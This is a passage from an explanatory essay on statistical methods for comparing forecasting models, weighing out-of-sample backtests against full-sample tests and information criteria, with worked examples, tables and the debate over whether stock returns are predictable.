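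Kolev and Karapandza tested 21 predictors of American stock returns and found that a researcher could often support or refute predictability just by moving the split date. Rossi and Inoue's published critical values did not fully solve this problem. In simulations modelled on the dividend–price ratio, with 1,200 observations, the largest-statistic test rejected a true null 13.25% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Kolev and Karapandza instead bootstrapped their own critical values. Once they allowed for every possible split, the out-of-sample results broadly agreed with the in-sample ones, which is roughly what Inoue and Kilian would have expected.

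### Why Hansen and Timmermann's simulation gives a different answer

In Hansen and Timmermann's simulation, the same search produced far fewer false discoveries out of sample than in-sample. This result and Inoue and Kilian's argument are both correct, because they use different critical values.

Hansen and Timmermann applied the usual in-sample threshold to both tests, which made the out-of-sample test so strict that its false-discovery rate reached 5% only after a search over 4,845 four-predictor models. Inoue and Kilian instead assume that each test has its own correct critical value, so a useless predictor passes either test 5% of the time. A search over 25 independent, useless predictors then produces at least one false discovery about 72% of the time with either test. Bringing both rates back to 5% requires a further correction for the search.

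A strict threshold also makes real effects harder to find, and the loss of power is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose an analyst has 100 observations and 25 independent candidates, one per model. If the analyst fits each model to the first 50 observations, scores it on the last 50 and applies the usual threshold of 3.84, the chance of at least one false discovery is about 15% when every candidate is useless. A full-sample test has the same 15% rate if the analyst requires a t-statistic of at least 2.72.

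Now suppose one candidate does have predictive power, with a true coefficient three times the standard error that 50 observations would give. The full-sample test detects it about 94% of the time and the split-sample test about 76%. If the coefficient is only two standard errors, the rates fall to 54% and 41%. At the same risk of false discovery, the full-sample test is clearly better.

But the full-sample analyst can set the threshold at 2.72 only by disclosing all 25 tries. If the analyst discloses one and uses 1.96, the risk of a false discovery goes back up to 72%, while the risk in the split-sample test with its strict threshold stays at 15% however many the analyst discloses. A reader who doesn't know how many models the analyst tried before the published one therefore has a good reason to ask for a backtest, as long as the analyst didn't also pick the split date to suit the result.

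## The case for full-sample model comparison

An analyst choosing between two models for their own use knows how many models they tried, so a backtest is less useful to them than to a suspicious reader. Diebold thinks it is of very little use to them, because the best ways of comparing models all use the full sample. His argument starts from the test he and Roberto Mariano wrote in 1991 and published in 1995, which others then adapted for backtests.

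### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test compares two sets of forecasts of the same series. Its null hypothesis is that the two have equal expected losses, so that the loss differential $d_t$ averages zero in the long run. The statistic is the average loss differential divided by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma_{\bar d}}$$

Under the null this is approximately a standard normal variable in large samples, so the usual 5% threshold of 1.96 applies.

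In Diebold's inflation example, the mean squared errors are 1.80 and 1.92, so the average loss differential is −0.12. Suppose there were 100 forecasts and the differentials had a standard deviation of 1.2. If the differentials were uncorrelated, the standard error would be 0.12 and the test statistic −1.0, which is far from significant. It would take about 385 forecasts for the same gap to be significant, and more if the differentials persisted from one date to the next. They often do, so the standard error has to allow for that correlation.

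The test's single assumption is that the loss differential has a constant mean, a constant positive variance, and correlations between dates that depend only on how far apart the dates are. Diebold accepts that this is never exactly true but considers it a reasonable approximation. If a recession surprises both forecasters, both losses jump, but much of the jump cancels in the difference. An analyst can check the assumption by plotting the differentials and looking for trends or breaks.

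The calculation does not depend on the source of the forecasts, which can be a survey, a prediction market, an expert's judgement or a company's secret model.

### Why comparing models is harder

Many researchers use the Diebold-Mariano test to compare models, running each through a backtest and treating the results as two sets of forecasts. Diebold says he and Mariano never intended this, but admits they were partly responsible because they speculated about it in their closing remarks.

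A forecast depends on a model and on estimates of its coefficients. In an expanding-window backtest those estimates become more precise as the origin moves forward, so the average loss differential drifts even if the relationship is stable. Diebold thinks this drift may often be small enough to ignore.

If one model nests another and its extra variable is useless, the two make identical forecasts once their coefficients are known exactly. The loss differential is then zero at every date, which violates the assumption of positive variance, and the usual normal approximation fails. Models that overlap without being nested can have the same problem. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) addresses it by adding a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic.

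Kenneth West, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken led the work on critical values for these cases. The right value can depend on whether the models are nested or linear, how the analyst estimates them, which window the backtest uses and how the test period grows with the sample. Diebold finds this tedious, but he mainly objects that simpler full-sample methods already compare models better.

### Tests that use every observation

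For two nested linear models, the standard full-sample method is the F-test. If the larger model has *k* coefficients, *q* of which the smaller model sets to zero, the statistic for *T* observations is

$$F = \frac{(SSR_{\text{small}} - SSR_{\text{large}})/q}{SSR_{\text{large}}/(T-k)}$$

where *SSR* is the sum of squared residuals from fitting each model to all the data. If the larger model is true and the noise is independent and normal with constant variance, the critical values are exact even in a tiny sample. Diebold calls this the uniformly most powerful test. That is slightly too strong, since a one-sided t-test has more power when the analyst knows the sign of the coefficient, as in Inoue and Kilian's simulations. But the t-test uses the full sample too.

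For models that aren't nested, or aren't linear, Diebold turns to Bayesian posterior odds:

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid y)}{p(M_2 \mid y)} = \frac{p(y \mid M_1)}{p(y \mid M_2)} \times \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}$$

The last ratio is the odds the analyst gave the two models before seeing the data *y*. The ratio before it, called the Bayes factor, compares their marginal likelihoods. If the analyst starts at even odds and the first model's marginal likelihood is three times the second's, the analyst should end up with odds of three to one in favor of the first. The data affect these final odds only through the Bayes factor, which uses every observation.

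### AIC and BIC with fifteen observations

Marginal likelihoods are often hard to calculate. BIC approximates the comparison in large samples, using only the number of estimated parameters *k* and the highest likelihood *L* that the model can give the data. AIC has a similar form but a different purpose, which is to find the model that comes closest to the process behind the data:

$$BIC = k\ln T - 2\ln L, \qquad AIC = 2k - 2\ln L$$

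Lower scores are better. For linear regressions with normal noise, Diebold rewrites both as the in-sample mean squared error multiplied by a penalty:

$$BIC:\; T^{k/T}\times MSE, \qquad AIC:\; e^{2k/T}\times MSE$$

Suppose an analyst has 15 observations and is choosing between a straight line, with two parameters, and a curve, with three. The line's mean squared error is 1.00 and the curve's is 0.86. AIC multiplies the line's error by 1.306 and the curve's by 1.492, for scores of 1.306 and 1.283. The lower score is better, so an analyst using AIC would choose the curve. BIC multiplies the same errors by 1.435 and 1.719, for scores of 1.435 and 1.478, so an analyst using BIC would choose the line.

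The table shows how far squared error must fall before each criterion favours the third parameter. It also gives the equivalent t-statistic and the chance of adding a useless parameter, assuming independent normal noise. For comparison, it includes adjusted R², an older measure that divides the squared residuals by *T* − *k*.

| Criterion | Required fall in squared error | Equivalent t-statistic | Chance of adding a useless parameter |
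|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R² | 7.7% | 1.00 | 34% |
| AIC | 12.5% | 1.31 | 22% |
| BIC | 16.5% | 1.54 | 15% |
| F-test at the 5% level | 28.3% | 2.18 | 5% |

Diebold describes the penalties in AIC and BIC as harsher than those in "traditional F and related tests". They are harsher than the penalty in adjusted R², but an F-test at the 5% level on 15 observations is much stricter than either. BIC becomes stricter than a 5% F-test only at about 60 observations, and AIC never does. An analyst who says "the full sample supports the curve" should say which criterion they used, because with 15 observations a 14% or 20% fall in squared error would satisfy some criteria but not others.

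AIC and BIC have different theoretical justifications. BIC is *consistent*, which means that if the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, BIC will almost certainly select it once the sample is large enough. AIC is *efficient*. Roughly, this means that when the truth is more complex than any candidate, and the analyst considers larger models as data accumulate, AIC selects approximations about as good as the best available. Diebold finds efficiency more attractive because the true process is "surely never among the models considered".

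Scores alone don't show whether one model's lead could be luck. Diebold points to two methods that use full-sample likelihoods. Quang Vuong's test takes as its null hypothesis that two models are equally close to the truth, and a method by Hansen and colleagues produces a set of models likely to contain the best one.

### What a backtest leaves out

The ten readings from the start show how a backtest and a full-sample fit are related. A line fitted to the first six readings leaves a sum of squared residuals of 1.94, and a line fitted to all ten leaves 4.82, so the last four readings added 2.88. The four squared forecast errors in the expanding-window backtest add up to 4.89, which is 2.01 more than this increase.

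For least squares this relationship is exact. Each squared forecast error equals what the new reading adds to the sum of squared residuals, plus an extra amount because the analyst estimated the line from fewer readings. A backtest total is therefore the growth in the in-sample total plus a penalty for imprecise coefficients. It does not directly include the 1.94 from the first six readings.

The same relationship lies behind the formula from Hansen and Timmermann for a backtest with one extra predictor. The general version, which appeared in *Econometrica* in 2015, replaces the squared t-statistics with Wald statistics. A Wald statistic *W* is the improvement in fit from the extra predictors divided by the noise variance. Let $T_n$ be the sum of the loss differentials in an expanding-window backtest, also divided by the noise variance. With *q* extra predictors that are weak or useless,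 constant noise variance and one-step forecasts,

$$T_n = W_n - W_{n_\rho} + q\log\rho + o_p(1)$$

Here $W_n$ uses all *n* observations, $W_{n_\rho}$ uses only the first share $\rho$ of them, and $o_p(1)$ is an error that disappears as the sample grows. If the noise variance changes or the forecast horizon is longer, a different constant replaces *q*.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the predictors and the noise behave in much the same way throughout the sample, so that averages of their squares and products settle at fixed values. The second is that the estimates from the expanding window converge in a regular way. A straight-line trend in calendar time violates the first assumption because its values keep growing. The same algebra then gives a penalty of about 3 log ρ for the slope, three times the usual amount.

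Hansen and Timmermann also checked the result in smaller samples. In simulations with 200 observations and six kinds of data, the correlation between the backtest statistic and the formula was between 0.93 and 0.98, even though some backtests had only 34 forecasts.

Subtracting the early statistic discards the early evidence and also adds noise. Even if the predictor is useless, that statistic varies randomly from sample to sample, and the analyst has to set a critical value that allows for this variation. Moving the first estimation period from 25% to 75% of the data reduces power as much as throwing away 42% of the sample. Hansen and Timmermann warn against reading the formula as a recommendation to start the backtest as early as possible, because their theory needs enough initial data for the first estimates to behave well.

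Diebold (2013), in *On the Wastefulness of (Pseudo-) Out-of-Sample Predictive Model Comparisons*, found the loss of power unsurprising because he could not see how anything could systematically beat the standard full-sample tests of nested hypotheses. Hansen and Timmermann say backtests may still be worth running to see how much estimation error harms forecasts.

### The marginal likelihood as a running forecast test

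Some full-sample criteria, most clearly the marginal likelihood, are themselves forecast tests. The two approaches therefore differ less sharply than participants in the debate suggest.

In a simple example, a series rises three times and then falls. Model A fixes the probability of a rise at one half, so it gives the whole series a probability of 1/16. Model B treats the probability of a rise as unknown, with a uniform prior between zero and one.

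Model B's forecasts change as the data arrive. Its probability of a rise is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one rise and 3/4 after two. After three rises, it gives a fall a probability of 1/5. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole series:

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac15 = \tfrac1{20}$$

This is model B's marginal likelihood, the probability of the full series averaged over the prior. Model A scores slightly higher, at 1/16 against 1/20. If the analyst instead chose model B's parameter after seeing the data, the best value would be 3/4, which gives the series a probability of 0.105 and makes model B look better than model A. Model B scores lower in the running test because its early forecasts use little or no data to estimate the parameter.

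In general, the log marginal likelihood is the sum of the logs of the probabilities that the model gave to each observation one step ahead:

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid M) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, M)$$

A Bayesian who compares marginal likelihoods is running an expanding-window forecast test that starts at the first observation. Unlike the usual backtest, this test scores whole probability distributions instead of point forecasts and averages over parameter values instead of using one estimate. It also sets no data aside for an initial estimate, so every observation counts toward the score.

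Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, extended the link to cross-validation, in which an analyst hides some observations, fits the model to the rest and scores its predictions of the hidden ones. If the order of the data carries no information, the log marginal likelihood equals the sum of the average cross-validation scores for each number of hidden observations, from one to all of them.

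A drawback of including every size of hidden set is that when all the data are hidden, the model's predictions come entirely from the prior. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. They show the prior's effect with 100 observations from a true straight line and three candidate models. The table gives the log marginal likelihoods (higher is better) under three priors for the coefficients other than the intercept.

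| Prior variance | Flat line | Straight line (true) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |

On the same data, the odds favour the true line over the flat one by about 26 to 1 with the tightest prior, but favour the flat line by about 7 to 1 with the vaguest. A vague prior lowers the true line's score because it spreads the early forecasts over absurdly steep slopes.

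Fong and Holmes suggest training each model on some data before scoring it. When they set aside at least 10% of the data for training, the true line scored highest under all three priors. This makes the Bayesian method more like an ordinary backtest. It also has the backtest's main disadvantage, which is that the training data no longer count as evidence for or against the model. How much to set aside depends on how far the analyst trusts the prior.

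### AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation

AIC has a similar link with leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the analyst leaves out one observation at a time, fits the model to the others and scores its prediction of the one left out. Mervyn Stone proved in 1977 that, under suitable conditions, choosing models this way is equivalent to using AIC in large samples.

In least squares, leaving a point out of the fit multiplies its error by $1/(1-h)$, where *h* measures how strongly that point pulls the fitted line towards itself. Across all the points, *h* averages *k*/*T*. If every point had that average pull, the mean squared error would increase by a factor of $1/(1-k/T)^2$. When *k* is small compared with *T*, this factor and AIC's $e^{2k/T}$ are both close to $1 + 2k/T$.

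AIC approximates leave-one-out cross-validation well for the ten readings. The straight line's in-sample mean squared error is 0.48. AIC, which needs one fit, raises it to 0.72, and leave-one-out cross-validation, which needs ten, gives 0.73.

However, leave-one-out cross-validation differs from forecasting because it uses later readings to predict earlier ones, and most of the hidden points have neighbours on both sides. AIC likewise estimates the error on new data from the same range as the old. Extending a trend into the future means predicting beyond that range, where the error is larger (1.47σ² for year eleven in the ten-reading example, against 1.2σ² within the range) and grows with the distance of the forecast.

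### Predictive least squares

The backtest can also serve as a selection rule. In *predictive least squares*, the analyst averages each model's squared one-step forecast errors over an expanding window and picks the model with the lowest average, without any significance test. In 1992 C. Z. Wei proved that this method is consistent, like BIC, provided that the backtest covers nearly all the data.

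Hansen and Timmermann's theorem suggests roughly why. With one extra predictor, the larger model wins the backtest if $W_n - W_{n_\rho}$ exceeds $\log(1/\rho)$. If the first estimate always uses five observations, this threshold is log(*n*/5), or 3.0 for a sample of 100 and 5.3 for a sample of 1,000. BIC's threshold for $W_n$ is approximately log *n*, or 4.6 and 6.9 for the same sample sizes. Both thresholds rise at the same rate as the sample grows, so a useless predictor eventually has almost no chance of passing either. This is only a heuristic, because the theorem requires the first estimation period to be a fixed share of the sample.

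When that share is fixed, the threshold stops rising. If the first estimate always uses half of the data, the threshold stays at 0.69, and the formula implies that a useless predictor wins the backtest about 21% of the time, however long the series is. *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) describes backtests of this kind as comparable to AIC, which in large samples adds a useless predictor almost 16% of the time. *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* (Inoue and Kilian, 2006) is less favourable. It finds that backtests with standard splits can keep choosing models with too many parameters, and that this makes forecasts worse in finite samples.

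The length of the test period therefore determines what kind of criterion the analyst is using. An analyst who holds back the last fifth of the data penalizes complexity quite differently from one who starts forecasting at the sixth observation, though both would say they chose the model that forecast best.

Diebold expects BIC to do better than predictive least squares in finite samples, because BIC uses all the data. He accepts that predictive least squares has a sound large-sample justification, since the early data it discards eventually stop mattering, but BIC has the same justification and takes less work. It appears that no selection rule can be both consistent, like BIC, and efficient, like AIC, so predictive least squares cannot offer both advantages.

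### Studying particular periods

Diebold then asks whether backtests are still useful for comparing models, and answers with a "cautious yes". Backtests can show when one model forecast better than another, which a single full-sample score cannot show.

When a full-sample test shows that one model is closer to the truth, comparing forecast errors date by date may show that nearly all of its advantage came from recessions. Diebold cites work by David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou, who argued from out-of-sample results that stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions. An analyst can easily extend the Diebold–Mariano test to such questions by regressing the loss differential on a recession indicator and checking whether its average differs between recessions and expansions.

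Out-of-sample tests need the data as they stood when each forecast would have been made. This is easy with share prices, which aren't revised, but most macroeconomic statistics are, and accounting for the revisions makes the statistical theory even harder.

The published version of Diebold's paper is slightly more favorable to backtests than the 2012 draft. He wrote in the draft's abstract that they "may be useful" for learning about past performance, and in 2015 that they remain useful "for certain tasks", perhaps most notably for studying historical episodes.

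### What the optimality results assume

Diebold's claim that full-sample methods are optimal combines several results that hold under different conditions. The F-test is exact with 15 observations, but only if the larger model is true. Posterior odds are also exact in small samples, but they implicitly assume that one of the candidate models is true, as Diebold notes in a footnote. If none is, the marginal likelihood still measures how well each model predicted the data one step at a time, but the posterior odds can no longer be read as the odds that a model is correct.

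AIC is efficient even when none of the candidate models is true, which is why Diebold prefers it. But efficiency is a large-sample property and concerns a set of models that grows with the data, so it gives no guarantee to someone choosing between two curves with 15 data points. In the table above, AIC adds a useless third parameter 22% of the time with 15 observations, compared with 16% in large samples. With the standard small-sample correction, AIC adds the parameter only if squared error falls by at least 22.5%, rather than 12.5%, which makes it stricter than BIC.

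BIC has a similar weakness. It approximates the log marginal likelihood by omitting terms that do not grow with the sample, including the effect of the prior. These terms hardly matter with thousands of observations, but with 15, BIC's penalty for an extra parameter is only 2.7 on the same scale, and the omitted terms can easily be as large. In Fong and Holmes's example, changing the prior shifted the comparison by more than 10 on this scale.

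Backtests also have small-sample problems, and fewer forecast errors to work with, so these weaknesses don't by themselves favour splitting the data. They do limit Diebold's argument that discarding data must lose something, which is strongest when the analyst can use all the data efficiently. When every candidate model is wrong and the sample is tiny, none of the results he cites identifies the best method.

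## Whether the aim is a true model or an accurate forecast

An analyst may compare two models to learn which is closer to the truth or to get better forecasts, and the same model may not be best for both purposes. Inoue and Kilian had the first purpose in 2002, when they set out to determine whether a predictive relationship exists "in population", meaning in unlimited data. They called this "conceptually different" from selecting the better forecasting model, and noted that a forecaster may do well to choose a model that is wrong.

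This can happen because the forecaster has to estimate the size of every effect the model includes. If an effect is real but small, the error in estimating it can hurt the forecast more than leaving it out would.

### What one more coefficient costs

Suppose y equals *bx* plus noise, where x and the noise are independent, average zero and have variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma^2$. One forecaster leaves x out and always predicts zero, which gives an error of $bx + u$. Another estimates *b* from *n* observations and predicts $\hat b x$, which gives an error of $u - (\hat b - b)x$. The expected squared errors are approximately

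$$\text{without } x:\ \sigma^2 + b^2\sigma_x^2 \qquad\qquad \text{with } x:\ \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Both forecasters pay $\sigma^2$ for the noise. Including x therefore helps only if

$$|b| > \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_x\sqrt n}$$

The right-hand side is the standard error of the estimate, so a predictor improves forecasts only if its true effect is larger than its standard error.

With 16 observations and both variances equal to 1, the standard error is 0.25 and estimating the coefficient adds 0.0625 to the expected squared error. Including an effect of 0.2 reduces that error by only 0.04, so the forecaster should leave it out even though it is real. An effect of 0.3 is worth including because it reduces the error by 0.09, but a 5% significance test would detect it only about 22% of the time, so a forecaster who insists on significance will usually discard a useful predictor.

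In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018) derived nearly the same rule for a model that already contains a constant and another predictor. The break-even effect in their version is slightly below one standard error (0.98 with 50 observations), no matter how strongly the two predictors are correlated.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the true effect. An analyst sees only the t-statistic, whose square is on average 1 higher than the square of the true effect measured in standard errors. The squared t-statistic therefore averages 2 at the break-even point, so Castle and colleagues suggest including a predictor when its t-statistic exceeds √2, or about 1.41. This is AIC's large-sample threshold, equivalent to a test at the 16% level.

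No threshold is best for every effect. The table continues the example with 16 observations, treating the noise variance as known. It gives the expected squared error above the unavoidable 1.00.

| True effect | Always leave x out | Always include x | Include if significant at 5% | Include if t exceeds 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
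| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.152 | 0.103 |

When the true effect is 0.3, including x only when it passes the 5% test gives worse forecasts than never using x. The estimate has to reach 0.49 to be significant, so the forecaster includes x mainly in samples where the estimate is, by chance, much too large, and then uses that estimate to forecast.

Castle and colleagues calculate that, with 50 observations, selecting the predictor by a 5% test lowers the squared forecast error by at most 1.8% and raises it by at most 3%, compared with always including it. Their formula leaves out the exaggeration, and allowing for it reduces the largest gain to about 1.4%. These differences are small for one coefficient, but a forecaster with many weak candidate predictors faces the same choice for each.

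### True coefficients or estimated ones

Some forecast tests serve the aim of finding a true model, and others serve the aim of forecasting accurately. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) distinguishes tests of how accurate models would be with their true coefficients from tests of how accurate they are with estimated ones.

West's 1996 theory, and Clark and McCracken's own work on nested models, concern how well models would forecast if their true coefficients were known. The small model can never forecast better than the large one in that case, because the two are identical if *b* is zero and the large model forecasts better otherwise. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore means that x matters, which is also what an in-sample t-test is used to check.

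Todd Clark and Kenneth West made this kind of test easier to run. They compensate the large model for its estimation noise by subtracting the squared difference between the two forecasts from its squared error:

$$f_t = e_{\text{small},t}^2 - \left[e_{\text{large},t}^2 - (\hat y_{\text{small},t} - \hat y_{\text{large},t})^2\right]$$

The analyst then tests whether the average of $f_t$ is above zero, using normal critical values as an approximation. This is an encompassing test, because $f_t$ simplifies to $2e_{\text{small}}(e_{\text{small}} - e_{\text{large}})$.

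The next table shows what the adjustment does if the forecaster always estimates *b* from the latest 16 observations.

| True effect | Average advantage of the large model | After Clark and West's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.0225 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.0275 | 0.18 |

With an effect of 0.2 and enough forecasts, Clark and West's test will almost certainly reject the null in favour of the large model, even though the small model forecasts better. The test is working correctly, since x does help to predict y. But someone who used this result to choose a model would get worse forecasts.

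Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed a test in 2006 for the other purpose, accurate forecasting. Their null hypothesis is that the two forecasts are equally accurate when made with estimated coefficients, as they are in practice. The small model can be the more accurate one, and in the example it should be for any effect below 0.25.

Their theory needs a rolling window of fixed length. In an expanding window, estimation error gradually disappears, which removes the reason to prefer a small model that omits a real effect. The theory also assumes that the window is short compared with the number of forecasts, and Clark and McCracken found little simulation evidence on how many forecasts are enough. But it requires less of the data, since the series need not behave the same way throughout, and nested models cause no special difficulty.

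Clark and McCracken extended this type of test to expanding windows by assuming that the extra predictors have weak effects that shrink as the sample grows. Their break-even effect for a rolling window is exactly one standard error, as in the rule above. It is lower for an expanding window because later forecasts use better estimates. If the window grows from 16 observations to 32, the break-even effect falls from 0.25 to about 0.21.

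### Can anyone predict stock returns?

Economists have debated these two aims at length in research on the equity premium, the return on shares above the return on a safe asset. Dozens of papers proposed variables to predict it, such as the dividend–price ratio and interest rates, mostly on in-sample evidence. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2008) compared forecasts based on these variables with a forecast equal to the average premium to date.

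In a 2004 version, they reported that "not a single one" would have helped a real investor to beat this average, and that most would have hurt. The published article says more broadly that the models had predicted poorly for 30 years, both in-sample and out of sample, and that they seemed unstable.

John Cochrane accepted that return forecasts were poor out of sample but argued that this cannot show returns are unpredictable. In *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (2006), he simulated a world in which all variation in the dividend yield comes from changes in expected returns, and found that out-of-sample results are typically poor even there.

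Suppose a predictor truly explains 4% of the variation in yearly returns, and an analyst has 80 years of data and starts forecasting after the first 20. Under Hansen and Timmermann's formula for expanding-window tests, the predictor lowers the squared error by only about 1.8% on average, and it does worse than the historical average about 44% of the time. An ordinary 5% t-test on all 80 years also misses the effect about 55% of the time. The formula assumes a predictor less persistent than the dividend yield, so these figures are only a guide.

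Cochrane's positive evidence comes from dividends. If prices are high relative to dividends, then either future returns will be low or dividends will grow quickly (setting aside the possibility that the ratio rises forever). In logarithms, the relationship is approximately

$$b_r = 1 - \rho\phi + b_d$$

where $b_r$ and $b_d$ are the slopes from regressing next year's return and dividend growth on the dividend yield, $\phi$ is the share of the yield that persists to the following year, and $\rho$ is a constant a little below 1. With $\rho$ at 0.96 and $\phi$ at 0.94, $b_r - b_d$ is about 0.10. A yield 10% above normal must therefore come before a return about one percentage point higher, dividend growth about one point lower, or some mixture of the two.

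Dividend growth shows almost no response to the dividend yield, which suggests that returns do respond. Cochrane calculates that such a weak response would have a probability of roughly 1–2% if returns were unpredictable, while a direct test of whether the yield predicts returns gives about 20%. The stronger result depends on an upper limit for $\phi$. If $\phi$ could be as high as 1.04, $1 - \rho\phi$ would be zero and neither returns nor dividend growth would have to be predictable. Cochrane considers a limit sensible because the yield would otherwise tend to drift without bound, but he assumes this limit rather than estimating it from the regression.

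Cochrane largely agrees with Welch and Goyal about the practical use of return forecasts. An investor who fits a regression to past data and trades on it will usually do badly, even when expected returns account for all movements in the price–dividend ratio. They still disagree over whether returns are predictable at all. The distinction between seeking a true model and seeking an accurate forecast doesn't fully settle that disagreement, because Welch and Goyal also found weak and unstable in-sample results.

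In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, John Campbell and Samuel Thompson tried to improve the forecasts by restricting them. They ignored a coefficient if its sign contradicted economic theory, and replaced any negative forecast of the premium with zero, because investors would be unlikely to hold shares if they expected to be worse off for it. With these restrictions, the variables that were significant in-sample generally forecast the premium better than its historical average did.

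If the forecaster in the 16-observation example knows that *b* can't be negative and sets any negative estimate to zero, the average squared error from estimating an effect of 0.2 falls from 0.0625 to 0.043, close to the 0.04 from leaving x out. The break-even effect drops from 0.25 to 0.21. Theory can therefore make a weak predictor useful without more data. However, Campbell and Thompson chose their restrictions after Welch and Goyal had reported the failures, so their result is less convincing than success on new data would be. In a follow-up, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov found that most published predictors had lost their support by 2020.

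### Selecting a model for its forecasts

If the aim is accurate forecasts, power and false positives matter only through their effect on forecast errors. In *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, Inoue and Kilian judged backtests and information criteria by the true forecast error of the models selected, and allowed every candidate model to be wrong. They still preferred information criteria, which use the full sample, at least in a stable environment. Costantini and Kunst report that in Inoue and Kilian's simulations, BIC did better than picking the backtest winner over much of the range of coefficients.

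The theory behind this assumes that each true effect stays fixed while the sample grows. Every true effect eventually becomes many times its standard error, so the forecaster should include them all, and the two aims no longer conflict. Inoue, Rossi and Jin showed in *Consistent Model Selection* that a rolling-window backtest also selects the right model in this setting if the window grows more slowly than the sample.

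In a real sample, though, many effects are close to the break-even point. Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, therefore made the effects shrink as the sample grows, so that deciding whether to include a predictor stays difficult. They compared three procedures:

- The forecaster selects the predictors by AIC and estimates their coefficients, using the full sample for both steps.
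- The forecaster selects the predictors by a backtest and then estimates their coefficients on the full sample.
- The forecaster selects the predictors on one part of the data and estimates their coefficients on the other.

For many effect sizes, Hirano and Wright found that AIC gave the most accurate forecasts, followed by the backtest and then the split sample. A backtest's result depends on the order of the observations. In a stable environment that order carries no information about the coefficients, so it only adds noise to the choice of model. Bagging removes much of this noise, and its averaging also softens the all-or-nothing choice that made the 5% test do so badly in the example above. Backtests and split samples performed well with bagging, so their poor results come largely from the conventional way of using them.

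Many forecasters adopt the more complex model only if its advantage in a backtest is statistically significant. Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, objected that this treats a decision as a hypothesis test. A forecaster has to use some model, and often has no reason to favour the simple one when the evidence is inconclusive. Kunst simulated series of about 100 observations and compared two simple models on ten forecasts each. Averaged over the range of coefficients, the Diebold–Mariano test found no significant difference between the models about 90% of the time. Any test has little power with only ten forecasts, but Kunst's objection would also apply to a powerful test.

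Costantini and Kunst then examined whether the extra test improves forecasts. In their main simulations, the simple model predicts each value from the one before, and the complex model also uses the latest unexpected shock. Although they generated the data from the complex model, the simple model forecast better over a sizable range of coefficients with 50 observations, as one would expect from the one-parameter rule. This range was smaller with 100 observations.

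Picking the backtest winner worked like a significance test at a level of about 15–20%, close to the 16% that Castle and colleagues recommend. Also requiring statistical significance lowered the level to 5%, if the critical values were correct. This stricter rule improved forecasts when the extra term's coefficient was zero or nearly zero, but made them worse when it was large. By 100 observations, picking the winner alone was better for most coefficients.

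Costantini and Kunst also used two more realistic designs, one based on American output growth and one on British inflation. The table shows the mean squared error of the final forecast, with output errors in units of 0.0001. As before, "complex" models include terms for past shocks and "simple" models do not. Both tests use a 5% significance level.

| How the forecaster chooses | Output, 100 observations | Output, 200 | Inflation, 100 | Inflation, 200 |
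|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the simple model | 1.115 | 1.037 | 0.174 | 0.183 |
| Always the complex model | 1.133 | 1.044 | 0.197 | 0.206 |
| Backtest winner | 1.113 | 1.041 | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| Backtest plus Diebold–Mariano test | 1.112 | 1.038 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
| Backtest plus Giacomini–White test | 1.114 | 1.040 | 0.175 | 0.183 |
| AIC | 1.131 | 1.041 | 0.177 | 0.190 |

The choice hardly matters for output growth. With 100 observations, adding the Diebold–Mariano test improved the forecast in 123 of 1,000 simulated series and worsened it in 122. Both tests helped for inflation, because the simple model was better on average and the tests nearly always selected it. Costantini and Kunst write in their conclusion that the Diebold–Mariano test made the inflation forecasts less accurate, but their figures show that it made them more accurate.

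The Giacomini–White test did worse in the main simulations, even though its null hypothesis matches the forecaster's aim. At a 5% level, it requires strong evidence that the complex model is more accurate, so the forecaster keeps the simple model even when the complex one is probably somewhat better. Costantini and Kunst suggest that a level of around 50% might produce better forecasts, which would amount to choosing whichever model seems more accurate. In the published version, they conclude that significance tests bring some gains in small samples, but that the evidence against using them to select forecasting models is stronger overall.

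## What happens when relationships change over time

Most of the results so far assume that the relationship between a predictor and the series it predicts stays the same. A change in that relationship over time, called a *structural break*, weakens the argument for using every observation, because the early data then reflect conditions that no longer hold. A model can fit the whole sample well and no longer be useful by the end of it. Many forecasters who accept that in-sample tests have more power still run backtests because they believe only later data can show that a model has stopped working.

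### Can a break create a false finding?

Inoue and Kilian replied that a break cannot make an in-sample test detect predictability that never existed. Their null hypothesis is that the coefficient on x is zero at every date. If the coefficient changes, it must differ from zero at some date, so rejecting the null is correct.

This applies only to breaks in that coefficient. If the average of y shifts instead, a slow-moving x may happen to shift at about the same time, and an analyst who assumes a constant average can mistake the coincidence for a relationship.

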